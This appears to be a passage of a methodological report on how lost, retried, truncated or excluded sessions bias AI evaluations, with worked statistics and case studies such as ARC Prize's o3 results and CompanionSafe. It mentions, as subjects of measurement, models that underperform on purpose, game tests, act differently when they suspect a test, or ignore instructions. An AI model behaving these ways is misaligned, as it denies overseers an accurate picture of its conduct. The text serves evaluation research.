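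Pilots cause a subtler bias when the behaviour is rare, because researchers may revise a scenario until the behaviour appears. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) had to do this in *Propensity Inference*, a study of models acting against people's wishes, because their first scenarios typically produced no cases. If researchers revise a scenario in which the model faces replacement this way, and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they kept the version that happened to score high with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each revision on random combinations of settings and randomly chosen models.

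### A model plan

In this hypothetical experiment, simulated users press a model to accept false claims. The researchers want to know whether the model gives in more often when its system prompt describes the user as an expert.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of started sessions in which the model endorses the claim by its eighth turn, with the expert prompt minus without it |
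| Start | The software sends the first user message and numbers the session |
| Planned number | 800 sessions: 200 claims × 2 prompts × 2 repeats, in random order |
| Limits | 8 model turns, 2,000 tokens per response, 20 minutes per session |
| Model endorses the claim | Score 1, however the session ends afterwards |
| Eight turns without endorsement | Score 0 |
| Model leaves before endorsing | Score 0; report the number |
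| Safety filter ends the session before endorsement | Score 0, since real users would meet the same filter; report the number |
| Response reaches the token limit | Grade the text so far and continue the conversation |
| Crash, provider error or time limit before endorsement | Missing |
| Researcher stops a session by hand before endorsement | Missing; record the reason |
| Retries | Resend a request up to three times if the provider reports overload or a lost connection and no text has arrived; log every attempt |
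| Replacement | None |
| Stopping rule | Finish all 800 sessions before anyone compares the prompts |
| Pilot | 40 sessions on 20 other claims, to set limits; never part of the results |
| Model version | One dated version, all sessions within seven days; if the provider changes or withdraws it, stop and report what exists |
| Void run | More than 5% missing under either prompt; publish the counts, fix the fault and register a new run |
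| Main analysis | Leave out missing sessions; give a 95% confidence interval that treats sessions on the same claim as related |
| Sensitivity analyses | Repeat with the most and least favourable scores for missing sessions, and with filter stops treated as missing |

The 5% limit is meant to bound the error from leaving out missing sessions. If at most 5% are missing under each prompt, leaving them out can shift each rate by at most 5 percentage points and the difference between the two rates by at most 10. Researchers looking for a 3-point difference would need a stricter limit.

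Software can enforce parts of a plan. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) describes an earlier run that used six models although the design called for two. The program now reads the list of models from a locked file and aborts if the number of models differs from the number in the design.

### Retries and replacements

The ban on replacements may look wasteful, since the natural response to a failed session is to run it again. But reruns leave the 13.6% example at 13.6%. On each attempt, 12% of sessions show the behaviour and finish, and another 12% break off and run again, so the share of final sessions with the behaviour is

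0.12 + 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.12² × 0.12 + … = 0.12 / (1 − 0.12) = 13.6%

and the data set has no gaps. A single retry also gives 13.6% among finished sessions, while cutting the missing share from 12% to 1.4%. A reader who applied the ceiling on the error would conclude that the missing sessions could matter by 1.4 points at most, when the true error is 6.4.

This calculation treats every attempt as a draw from the same process. If some prompts fail more often than others, rerunning a failed prompt helps somewhat because it restores that prompt's weight in the average, which replacing it with a new random prompt would not do.

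Rodionov (2026) faced this problem when testing agents on unfamiliar games for *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. Struggling agents play for longer, so their games are more likely to be interrupted, and replacing only the interrupted games would raise the scores. Rodionov's rule was to rerun the whole block of 25 games instead, which happened once. This works well for interruptions such as an outage, which spoils the block regardless of how any one game is going. It would not help if games broke off independently and the researcher reran the block until all 25 finished, because the final block would still contain only games that finished.

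Whether a rerun is fair depends on the cause of the failure. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, reruns sessions that time out or return an empty or unreadable answer, but not sessions that return a wrong answer. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of attempts, answers wrongly in 20% and times out in 30%. Rerunning the timeouts until the agent answers raises its score to 71%, although a user who tries once will get a correct answer half the time.

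*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* uses a narrower rule, rerunning only sessions whose outcome the test setup decided. In some of its email tasks, the agent encounters the hazard only after writing to someone. If the agent never writes, the study counts that as the agent's behaviour, not a fault in the setup.

Retries can also happen inside the software that contacts the model, where researchers may not notice them. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a retry in its own code, which attempts a request up to three times if any kind of error occurs. It calls the retry neutral because a run that fails all three times still counts as an error and nobody picks the best of several runs. That is reasonable for network faults, but the software keeps no record of the retries, so nobody can check whether particular responses triggered them. Järviniemi and colleagues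 do report that about 6% of their samples failed and another 1% succeeded after automatic retries. They argue that the losses did not depend on the outcomes.

### Stopping early because of the results

Simmons and colleagues also simulated researchers who start with ten observations per group, test after each additional one, and stop at the first significant result or at 50. When there was no real effect, these researchers still got a significant result 22% of the time. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results.

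Researchers can validly check results early if they use a stricter test. Testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points gives about a 14% chance of a false positive. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method lowers this to 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence at the early checks and uses a threshold close to the usual 5% at the last.

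Newer tests let the researcher check the results after every session. They use a running score that starts at 1. If there is no effect, the score's expected value never exceeds 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20. These tests usually need a larger maximum number of sessions to have the same chance of detecting a real effect. Any experiment that stops early on a strong result tends to exaggerate the effect, because it is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the result.

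A proper stopping rule can still change what a study covers. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planned to include an agent from another company in one experiment. In the pilot, that agent showed the failure under study in none of 120 sessions, so the pre-registered rule was to drop it. The paper reports this as a deviation and acknowledges that the finding was therefore not tested on an independent model. Without that disclosure, readers would have seen only the agents more prone to the failure.

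A researcher may end a session once the model makes an alarming remark and continue if it hasn't. Suppose each turn has an independent 10% chance of such a remark, and the researcher stops at the first one or after ten turns. The average share of alarming turns per session is then 23.5% rather than 10%, because a session that ends after an alarming first turn counts as 100% alarming. The transcript also can't show whether the model would have taken the remark back. The simplest remedy is to run every session to the planned length. If a session must stop at the first alarming remark, for safety or cost, the researcher should plan to score only whether one occurred within ten turns, which the early stop doesn't affect.

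### Leaving out transcripts because of what they contain

Some studies exclude transcripts because of what the model wrote. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave more widely, often filters out incoherent answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses a model to grade each answer for coherence and excludes those that score below a threshold. In one experiment, it also removes answers that consist of code or recipes. Filtering out incoherent answers is reasonable because researchers can learn little from them about a model's values.

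Misbehaviour rates can mislead when a treatment also affects coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) altered a model's internal activity in increasing doses and counted the share of all responses that were both coherent and misaligned. At high doses that share fell because most responses had become incoherent, which could be mistaken for recovery. At the highest dose, every response that was still coherent was misaligned. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are coherent and 40 of those are misaligned, and a higher dose leaves 10 coherent, of which 9 are misaligned. Coherent, misaligned responses fall from 40% to 9% of all responses, but the misaligned share of coherent responses rises from 50% to 90%. Readers need both percentages and the number of coherent responses.

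Transcripts in which the model says it is being tested are harder to deal with. Models may behave better when they suspect a test, so keeping these transcripts could understate how often models would misbehave in real use. But the suspicion is part of the model's response to the scenario. A model may be most suspicious where the temptation is most blatant, and dropping those sessions would leave mostly sessions with milder temptations.

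Suppose a model voices suspicion in 300 of 1,000 sessions, and misbehaves in 6 of those and in 70 of the other 700. Its misbehaviour rate is 7.6% across all the sessions and 10% without the 300. The 10% is the correct rate for real use only if the model would also have misbehaved in 10% of the 300 without the suspicion. If those sessions involved stronger temptations and it would have misbehaved in 20% of them, the correct rate would be 13%. If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, the correct rate would be 7.6%.

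Dropping such sessions is even riskier in a comparison, because one condition may arouse more suspicion than the other. Zhu and Wang face a similar problem with models that reason in a different language from the one assigned. They analyse every run by its assigned language, because the language a model uses is itself a result of the experiment. The equivalent for suspicious sessions is to report a main result that includes them, a second result that excludes them, and the number of suspicious sessions in each condition.

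*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) had a model search 3,120 transcripts from ten models for signs that they knew of the test. It flagged none, so the study didn't have to decide whether to include such transcripts. The result is only moderately reassuring, because the study relied on one small model that was told to flag only clear evidence, and a model can suspect a test without writing so.

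Filters for realism carry a similar risk if they run after the session, because a judge who reads the whole transcript may be reacting to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) avoids dropping anything by checking realism during the session. One model acts as an auditor and plays the users and surroundings of the model under test. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages and sends implausible ones back for rewriting before the model under test sees them. Together with more realistic scenarios, this cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47%.

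Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the temptations were now less conspicuous and some models missed them, which likely explains the drop. The changes had therefore altered the test as well as its realism. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied the auditor with system prompts, tools and code from real use in audits for reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task). Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of hacking did not change significantly. A lack of realism had not been hiding much misbehaviour in these experiments, though the result may differ for other behaviours and for models that are better at spotting tests.

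### Objections to pre-registration

Researchers exploring a new model's behavior often don't know what they will find, and a strict plan could keep them from following up a surprise. Simmons and colleagues and Vaccaro both accept exploration as long as the report labels it as such, and say that a separate confirmatory run can then test the surprise under a fixed rule. The many analysts who work with existing logs, the situation Dubois and colleagues mainly have in mind, can explore half the prompts and fix the rule before opening the sessions for the other half.

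Another objection is that registration means nothing when experiments are so easy to rerun. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt its benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. A researcher could run a study fifty times in private and register the version that worked. Vaccaro replies that cheap reruns make a commitment more necessary, and proposes that researchers declare how many prompts and models they had tried before registering. They could still lie, but they would have to make a false statement rather than just leave something out.

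*norregel* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Norwegian law, published the plan for its second run 79 seconds before the pilot began. The time stamps prove that order, but they can't rule out earlier private runs. A log that records every run as it starts and that nobody can edit afterwards is better evidence. The provider's bill is an outside check, since it should roughly match the cost of the logged sessions.

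Complete records have exposed errors before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape research relied heavily on striking anecdotes, and it began to collapse after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

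Thomas and colleagues propose registering a study and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that secret reruns are useless. They tried to produce false findings on two tasks by varying prompts and settings, then checked whether the false findings they produced carried over to the next model. In their pre-registered test, 6 of 7 did not carry over. Across all 20 models, 74% failed to carry over on one task and 73% on the other.

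The 73% is close to what chance alone would produce. The task was to judge which of two days' food had fewer calories. The true rate was 50%, and Thomas and colleagues counted 53 or more out of 100 as a false finding. A model that guessed at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of lucky results would vanish on the next model even if the prompts had no effect. The method does remove luck, which accounts for much of what a search through prompts finds, but it is less certain to remove the effect of a deliberately slanted prompt. A study registered on a random day in the period Thomas and colleagues examined would have waited only two weeks on average for the next model.

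Conversely, a model may disappear or change before the study ends. Companies can update the models they host without notice, which is one reason Zhu and Wang base their main analysis on open-weight models. Where that isn't possible, researchers can register an amendment, as *norregel* did when it dropped one of Google's Gemini models from its list. An amendment's timing matters more than its existence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of when agents stop searching, kept its plan and amendments in one append-only document and froze each amendment before the runs it governed. It also discloses that one amendment followed a failed hypothesis, so readers can give the later test less weight.

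## Accounting for every session and checking whether the lost ones differ

Researchers can't apply a rule about crashes and timeouts if the log doesn't show which sessions crashed and which timed out. The software should open a record for each session when it sends the first message and update it as the session goes on. If it writes the record only at the end, a session that crashes leaves no trace and drops out of the denominator unnoticed.

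### What to record

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Links the session to its task, its repeat number and any earlier attempt |
| Condition | Allows a comparison of losses between conditions |
| Start and end times | Show whether losses cluster around an outage |
| Stop reason | Separates finished sessions from those that a limit, a filter, an error or a person ended |
| Limits in force | Show how close the session came to each one |
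| Errors and retries | Show which sessions needed more than one attempt |
| Last turn reached | Shows how much of the planned session took place |

Inspect stores nearly all of this for every session. According to UK AISI, it also records any change to the limits during the run and whether another model took over part of the session. Each log's counts of sessions planned, completed without an error, and scored are worth comparing. The accuracy figure skips unscored sessions, so an accuracy of 70% could be based on 300 of 400 planned sessions. Inspect stores limits separately from errors, so the count of completed sessions can include some that a token limit cut short.

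UK AISI's *Log Files* recommends checking that a log has the status "success" before analysing it. This catches runs that stopped partway, but some logs with this status contain unfinished sessions. If a few sessions hang and someone kills the program, the researcher can have Inspect mark those sessions as terminated, and UK AISI explains that the repaired log may then count as a success. The feature is sensible because the same sessions might otherwise hang on every retry, but sessions that hang are among the most likely to differ from the rest.

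When a content filter stops a response, Inspect by default continues and scores whatever the agent produced, so the session looks like an ordinary failure unless you check the stop reason. Retrying a failed run can cause double counting, because Inspect writes a second log that reuses the finished sessions and leaves the first log in place. The overlap is easy to find because the two logs share a task identifier.

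### From sessions started to sessions analysed

Medical journals have had a standard way to present such counts since the 1990s. Under the CONSORT guidelines (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a trial report should include a diagram that follows patients from recruitment to analysis and gives the number lost at each step, with reasons, for each treatment. This table does the same for sessions, with invented counts for the hypothetical 800-session experiment in which simulated users press a model to accept false claims and half the system prompts describe the user as an expert.

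| | Expert prompt | No expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions planned | 400 | 400 |
| **Sessions started** | **400** | **400** |
| Reached the eighth turn | 371 | 384 |
| Model left | 9 | 4 |
| Safety filter ended the session | 3 | 2 |
| Time limit | 9 | 3 |
| Provider error after all retries | 6 | 5 |
| Crash | 2 | 2 |
| Researcher stopped the session | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome missing | 14 | 9 |
| **Sessions analysed** | **386** | **391** |
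| Model endorsed the claim | 97 (25.1%) | 78 (19.9%) |

In each column, the seven kinds of ending add up to the 400 sessions started. With the expert prompt, 17 sessions ended in a timeout, a provider error or a crash, but only 14 outcomes are missing. In the other three sessions, the model had already endorsed the claim, so they score 1 under the plan.

The table shows a flaw in that plan. A session that breaks off for one of these reasons can enter the analysis only as an endorsement, which raises the rate. Leaving out all 17 sessions lowers the rate from 25.1% to 24.5%. The difference is minor here, but it would grow if more sessions broke off.

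Nine sessions timed out with the expert prompt and three without it. If the prompt had no effect on timeouts, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in seven. The split is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but it gives the researcher a reason to read those twelve transcripts. If the report had given only a total of 23 missing outcomes, nobody outside the project would have known to ask about the uneven timeouts.

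### When it is safe to keep only completed runs

Published advice on log analysis is not entirely consistent about incomplete runs. Dubois and colleagues remove them in their own example, but also mention filling in the missing values or going ahead with incomplete data. In a later step, they recommend reading transcripts that hit a token limit or came close to a message limit. A researcher who has already deleted incomplete runs may have none of those transcripts left to read. Labelling the runs instead of deleting them avoids this problem.

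Their example uses Inspect Scout, Meridian Labs' tool for searching transcripts, and keeps only transcripts whose state is "complete". It isn't obvious which sessions this removes. Meridian Labs' *Transcripts* doesn't list "state" among the standard fields, but it does list one field for the error that ended a session and another for the limit that ended it. If 5 of 100 sessions ended in errors and 15 hit the token limit, the filter would leave 95 sessions if "complete" rules out only errors, and 80 if it also rules out limits.

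Dubois and colleagues also checked that each combination of model and test had the same number of sessions. This helps spot uneven losses, but it fails if someone has rerun lost sessions until the numbers matched. Their final set has 1,247 transcripts from four models, so the models didn't all contribute the same number. Readers can't tell whether the filter caused this difference without a count of what it removed.

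The filter does little harm when the researcher is building a tool to recognise some behaviour, since that only requires clear examples. It also does little harm when the share of sessions lost is much smaller than any difference of interest, because the error can't exceed that share.

Dropping truncated sessions is riskier when estimating rates. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in hacking challenges and found that some models abandoned a task instead of using tokens on it, claiming it was unsolvable. Such sessions end early and pass the filter, while an agent that keeps trying may reach the limit of 2.5 million tokens. If 10 of 100 agents give up and 20 reach the limit, dropping the 20 raises the abandonment rate from 10% to 12.5%. It probably raises the success rate too, since few agents that run out of tokens will have solved the task.

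The filter is least suitable for finding rare and serious acts. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database, where a few confirmed cases may be enough evidence and the main danger is missing one. Such an act may well crash the session, so the incomplete runs are the first place to look.

Even an interruption that has nothing to do with the model can remove an unrepresentative group of sessions. Suppose sessions start at a steady rate, half of them last ten minutes and half last an hour, and the researcher shuts everything down at six o'clock. At any moment, six out of seven running sessions are long ones, so the shutdown mostly cuts off long sessions. The researcher can correct for this by leaving out every session that started after five o'clock, including those that finished, but this requires a start time for each session.

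### Replies cut short without an error

All this works only if the log shows which sessions were cut short, which it sometimes doesn't. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, tested how much a model's score depends on the company hosting it. It ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and changed only the host. Every model's score differed between hosts.

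Some of the causes were visible failures, such as requests that a busy provider rejected or that passed a ten-minute time limit. Others were harder to see: some providers returned empty or cut-off replies before the model reached its token limit, and some cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised, even when Epoch AI had requested a higher one. Epoch AI dropped providers whose limits were too low for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on these questions.

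A cut-off reply usually has no final answer, so it counts as wrong. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so a hidden limit on reply length makes a model look weakest on the hardest questions. It also lowers the score of a model that reasons at length more than that of a concise one. However, not every score gap between providers reflects a real difference. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for gpt-oss, the model's score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

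Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain before it publishes a score. This works well for rejected requests, which depend mostly on how busy the provider is, but less well for timeouts, because repeated attempts favour those in which the model happened to be brief. A reply cut off without an error may never trigger a rerun.

Researchers can find silent truncation by comparing the token limit they requested with each reply's length and stop code. If they requested a limit of 32,000 tokens and the longest replies all end at 16,384, the provider is probably applying its own limit. Replies that end mid-sentence or lack the final line the prompt specified also suggest truncation.

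By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for failed calls and the first few calls to each model, so a truncated reply that was logged as a success may have no raw record. Researchers who suspect a problem can set Inspect to keep every raw request and response. The testing software can also cause truncation. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect describes a fix for long Gemini responses that had been stopping at a per-request cap.

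### Tasks that never ran

Some sessions are missing because the researcher couldn't start them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug-fixing problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, infrastructure trouble meant that OpenAI ran only 477 of them when it tested o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI also ran 477 for GPT-5, while Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI itself uses 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. Some need network access for their tests, for example, and others need software versions that conflict.

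Leaving out 23 of 500 problems can't shift a score by more than 4.6 percentage points, and the actual shift is probably much smaller. If the testers choose the omitted problems before running any model on them, the choice can't depend on what a model did. The main risk is in comparing models tested on different sets, since a lead of one or two points might come from the omitted problems. Testers can remove that doubt by publishing the list of omitted problems, so anyone can compare two models on the problems both were tested on.

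Testers can bias the results if they drop a problem because a model's session kept crashing on it. An agent that installs large software packages can use up the memory, as happened in Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench. The problem then looks broken even though the agent's approach caused the crash. Running the benchmark's own correct solution in the same environment helps to identify the cause. If that fails too, the fault is in the setup.

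OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* lists faults in the larger collection from which the 500 problems came, including tests that could fail because of the operating system or Python version.

### Turns missing from a finished session

A session can run to its planned end and still leave an incomplete transcript. The most common gap is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, which many companies keep private or release only as a summary. Kirgis and colleagues consider this reasoning especially important because a model's intentions often appear there before they affect what it does. They cite a test in which o3 considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly. Without the reasoning, the transcript of that session looks the same as one in which o3 never considered underperforming.

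Without the model's reasoning, a reader can't tell whether a wrong answer was a mistake or deliberate, or assume that the model didn't suspect a test just because it never said so. A summary of the reasoning helps, but it may leave out a passing remark. If 3% of summaries mention a suspicion of being tested, the model could have written one down in considerably more than 3% of sessions. A reader also can't quote the summary as the model's own words.

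In long sessions, software often replaces earlier turns with a short summary to fit the conversation in the context window. Developers call this compaction, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists it among the complications its tool is built to handle. If the log keeps only the summary, the reader can't see the original turns, and if it keeps only the original turns, the reader may think the model could still see them. Suppose the user forbids changes to a file at turn 5, the software compacts the conversation at turn 80, and the agent changes the file at turn 90. The agent may have ignored the instruction, or the summary may have left it out. A reader needs the text the model received at turn 90 to tell which.

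Compression and hidden reasoning can occur together. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on puzzles and games, runs its interactive games under two setups and reports the results separately. One setup lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other uses the model provider's own features, which compress long conversations and carry the model's reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders can't read. The provider's setup may well bring out more of what the model can do, but its record gives readers less evidence of why the model changed its plan.

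A missing system prompt makes it hard to tell whether the model did something on its own initiative. An agent that emails a regulator about fraud is much less remarkable if its system prompt told it to report wrongdoing. Even researchers may not have the full instructions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these can come from the benchmark, the software that runs the agent and the model's provider, so reconstructing what the agent saw can take some work. They want the full instructions in the log whenever someone uses it to judge whether an agent cheated.

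The same applies to tool output. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, in which error messages showed the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark". The path could have revealed to the agent that it was being tested, and researchers discovered this only later. If the logs had left out the error messages, a reader could not have explained why an agent seemed to guess it was in a test.

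Settings can also be lost before they reach the model. In one of Epoch AI's tests, an intermediary failed to pass the requested reasoning effort on to Amazon's servers, and gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Someone who looked only at the requested settings might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help the model.

### Checks for informative loss

Once every session has a record, researchers can look for signs that the lost sessions differ from the rest. The easiest check is to compare loss rates between conditions. However, an outage that happens to hit one condition can make the rates differ without causing bias, and equal rates don't rule out a serious bias. In the invented example where dropping incomplete sessions lowered a rate from 20% to 13.6%, condition A lost 12% of its sessions, most of them showing the behaviour. If condition B had lost 12% at random, the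 loss rates would have matched, but the false difference of 6.4 points would have remained.

When the sessions are attempts at tasks, other models' results on the same tasks show how hard the lost ones are. Suppose other models solve 60% of the tasks whose sessions were completed and 30% of those whose sessions were lost. The first group is then easier than the full set, so the score on it is probably too high. This check works only if the other models' own sessions were completed for nearly all the tasks.

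In a conversation, the turns before the break can help show whether the lost sessions differed from the rest. The comparison has to use the same turn in both groups, because models may behave differently late in a conversation. If a session broke off during turn 6, for example, its fifth turn should be compared with the fifth turn of sessions that continued. In the experiment with false claims, a researcher might count replies in which the model wavers but does not yet give in. Suppose this happens in 12% of continuing sessions at the matching turn, but in 6 of the 14 sessions with missing outcomes. If the lost sessions wavered at the same rate as the others, a count that high would occur less than 1% of the time. This suggests that in the lost sessions the model was more often about to give in.

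If the losses come from timeouts, researchers can also plot accuracy against response time. If slower answers are less accurate, the missing ones would probably have been even less accurate. The plot is little help when the losses come from a crash that affects quick and slow sessions alike.

Passing all four checks doesn't prove the loss is harmless. With only 14 lost sessions, the checks can easily miss a real difference. Even with a larger sample, they compare only what researchers recorded, while informative loss depends on what went unrecorded. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sessions crash at turn 6. The lost sessions match the others in condition, difficulty and behaviour up to turn 5, and the behaviour under study occurs in 180 of the 900 that finish. These same records would fit a true rate of about 20% if the crashes had nothing to do with the model, or 28% if the behaviour itself caused every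 crash.

Evidence from outside the transcripts can settle the question. This could be a provider's outage report, a server log that shows what the agent did last, or a rerun with the cause of the crash removed.

### ARC Prize and the missing answers of o3

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) documents a failure of these checks. In the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. In April 2025, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on 100 of these tasks at low, medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 tasks, and 82% of those answers were right. At medium effort, it returned answers to 93 and scored 53%.

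ARC Prize calculated those two percentages differently. It scored the seven missing answers at medium effort as wrong but left out the 63 missing answers at high effort. Leaving out the missing answers in both cases gives 82% at high effort and 57% at medium. Scoring them all as wrong gives about 30% at high effort and 53% at medium, which would make the extra effort look harmful.

ARC Prize had two reasons to distrust the 82%. Answers that came back sooner were more accurate, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens. The tasks that never returned an answer were also ones that the lower settings were less likely to solve. Both patterns suggest that hard tasks lead to long reasoning, which is more likely to run past the time limit and to end in a wrong answer. High effort made this worse, because o3 used more tokens than at medium effort even when it reached the same answer.

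For these reasons, ARC Prize kept the high-effort results off its leaderboard. It published them in its report, warning that they were unrepresentative and would probably be lower in a fuller test. The pattern was the same for o4-mini, which returned 29 of the 100 tasks at high effort, with 89% accuracy on those.

Fuller results came about two months later in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

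| ARC-AGI-1, high effort | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks returned in April 2025 | 37 of 100 | 29 of 100 |
| Accuracy on returned tasks | 82% | 89% |
| Missing answers scored as wrong | about 30% | about 26% |
| Later score | 60.8% | 58.7% |

Dropping the missing answers gave scores 21 points higher than the later ones for o3 and 30 points higher for o4-mini. Scoring them as wrong gave scores more than 30 points too low for each model. If o3 did as well on the 37 returned tasks the second time, it must have solved about 48% of the other 63. ARC Prize doesn't say whether OpenAI had changed the models in between, which could explain some of the difference, but the scores differed in the direction expected from the checks.

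The prediction was less reliable on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the models returned few tasks. At high effort, o4-mini returned 11 of 120 tasks and scored 18%, or two correct answers, and its later score was 6.1%. But o3 rose slightly, from 6% on 15 returned tasks to 6.5%. Its first score was based on about one correct answer, which is too few to infer much about the missing tasks.

ARC Prize traced the timeouts to its software, which sent each request and waited for the complete answer. Some providers have since added alternatives, such as OpenAI's background mode, in which the software submits a request and collects the answer later. Raising a time limit or switching to such a mode is better than any statistical correction because it gives the researcher the actual missing answers.

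Timeouts still happen, and ARC Prize acknowledges in its current testing policy that some reasoning levels, more often the higher ones, can't be completed reliably. It promises to state and explain each omission, which is better than leaving unexplained gaps in the leaderboard. But the policy doesn't set a minimum share of answers that a model must return. In April 2025, ARC Prize gave a place on the leaderboard to a result with 93 of 100 answers but not to one with 37, and outsiders can't tell what it would have done with 70.

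## Estimating a result when sessions are missing

o3 at high effort answered only 37 of ARC Prize's 100 tasks, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 30%, if every missing answer was wrong, to about 93%, if every one was right. Narrowing such a range requires assumptions about the missing sessions. Some methods need almost no assumptions and give a range, while others give a single figure but depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

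### Worst-case bounds

With Y for the outcome and R for completion, the rate over all sessions started is

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | R=1) · P(R=1) + P(Y=1 | R=0) · P(R=0)

The log contains everything needed to calculate the overall rate except P(Y=1 | R=0), the rate among the lost sessions, which must lie between 0 and 1. If n sessions were run, m are missing, and k of the remaining sessions showed the behaviour, the overall rate lies between k/n and (k + m)/n. The width of this range is m/n, the share of sessions that are missing.

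The economist Charles Manski proposed these bounds in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends them as a starting point because they require no theory of why sessions went missing. But the outcome must have a minimum and a maximum. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the bounds is ten times the share of sessions missing. For an outcome such as the number of insults in a session, there may be no upper bound.

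The range is narrow when an experiment loses only 1% or 2% of its sessions, as many experiments on language models do. The usual complaint about this method is that the range is too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried the method on surveys in 1953 and abandoned it for that reason.

For a difference between two conditions, the range of possible values is as wide as the two conditions' shares of missing sessions added together. If the difference among finished sessions is larger than this sum, the missing sessions can't reverse its direction.

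### The missing dialogues in CompanionSafe

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) tested ten models in the role of an AI companion, such as a friend or romantic partner. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and pressed the companion towards a particular kind of harm, such as manipulating the user or encouraging self-harm. Each model went through 1,300 settings four times, in separate dialogues of one, three, five and seven turns (a turn is a message and its reply). A judge model labelled a dialogue unsafe if any of the companion's replies showed that harm.

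Gemini's safety filter ended 819 of the 52,000 dialogues early, and Liao and colleagues left them out. The losses rose from 111 of 13,000 at one turn to 262 of 13,000 at seven turns.

These losses may well depend on what the companion said, because the simulated user is responding to it from the second turn on. If the companion goes along with talk of suicide, the user's next message may be darker and more likely to trip the filter, so unsafe dialogues would go missing more often. The bias could also run the other way, because the simulated user is instructed to keep pressing when the companion deflects, and a harsher message may trip the filter too.

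The 111 sessions lost at one turn are different, because the user writes first and the companion hasn't yet replied. These losses can still depend on the topic, since a filter is more likely to react to self-harm than to infidelity. Unsafe rates also differ by topic. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 27% of the infidelity dialogues but 3.8% of all dialogues.

The published counts are only weak evidence about the later losses. At one turn, the five models with the highest unsafe rates lost 54 dialogues and the other five lost 57. At seven turns, the figures were 139 and 123. We would expect this pattern if unsafe replies trip the filter, but a gap of 16 could easily be due to chance.

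The number of unsafe dialogues can be calculated from the reported rates and losses. At seven turns it was 3,581, so the lower bound is 3,581/13,000 and the upper bound is (3,581 + 262)/13,000.

| | Reported | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models, one turn | 9.80% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| All ten models, seven turns | 28.14% | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, five turns | 5.09% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
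| GPT-5.6 Luna, seven turns | 5.39% | 5.3% | 6.9% |

The main finding of Liao and colleagues holds by a wide margin. Whatever the lost dialogues would have contained, the unsafe rate rose by between 17.0 and 19.8 points from one turn to seven. Luna's reported rise from five turns to seven is uncertain, since the true change could be anything from −1.4 to +1.9 points. Eight of the ten models had a reported rise over that interval, and all but Luna and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro still show a rise in the worst case.

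The paper's formula for the unsafe rate divides by all 1,300 dialogues, but the rates in its results table are based only on the completed ones. As written, the formula would count every lost dialogue as safe, which gives the lowest figures in the table above. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main finding, but anyone who multiplies the published rates by 1,300 will get slightly wrong counts.

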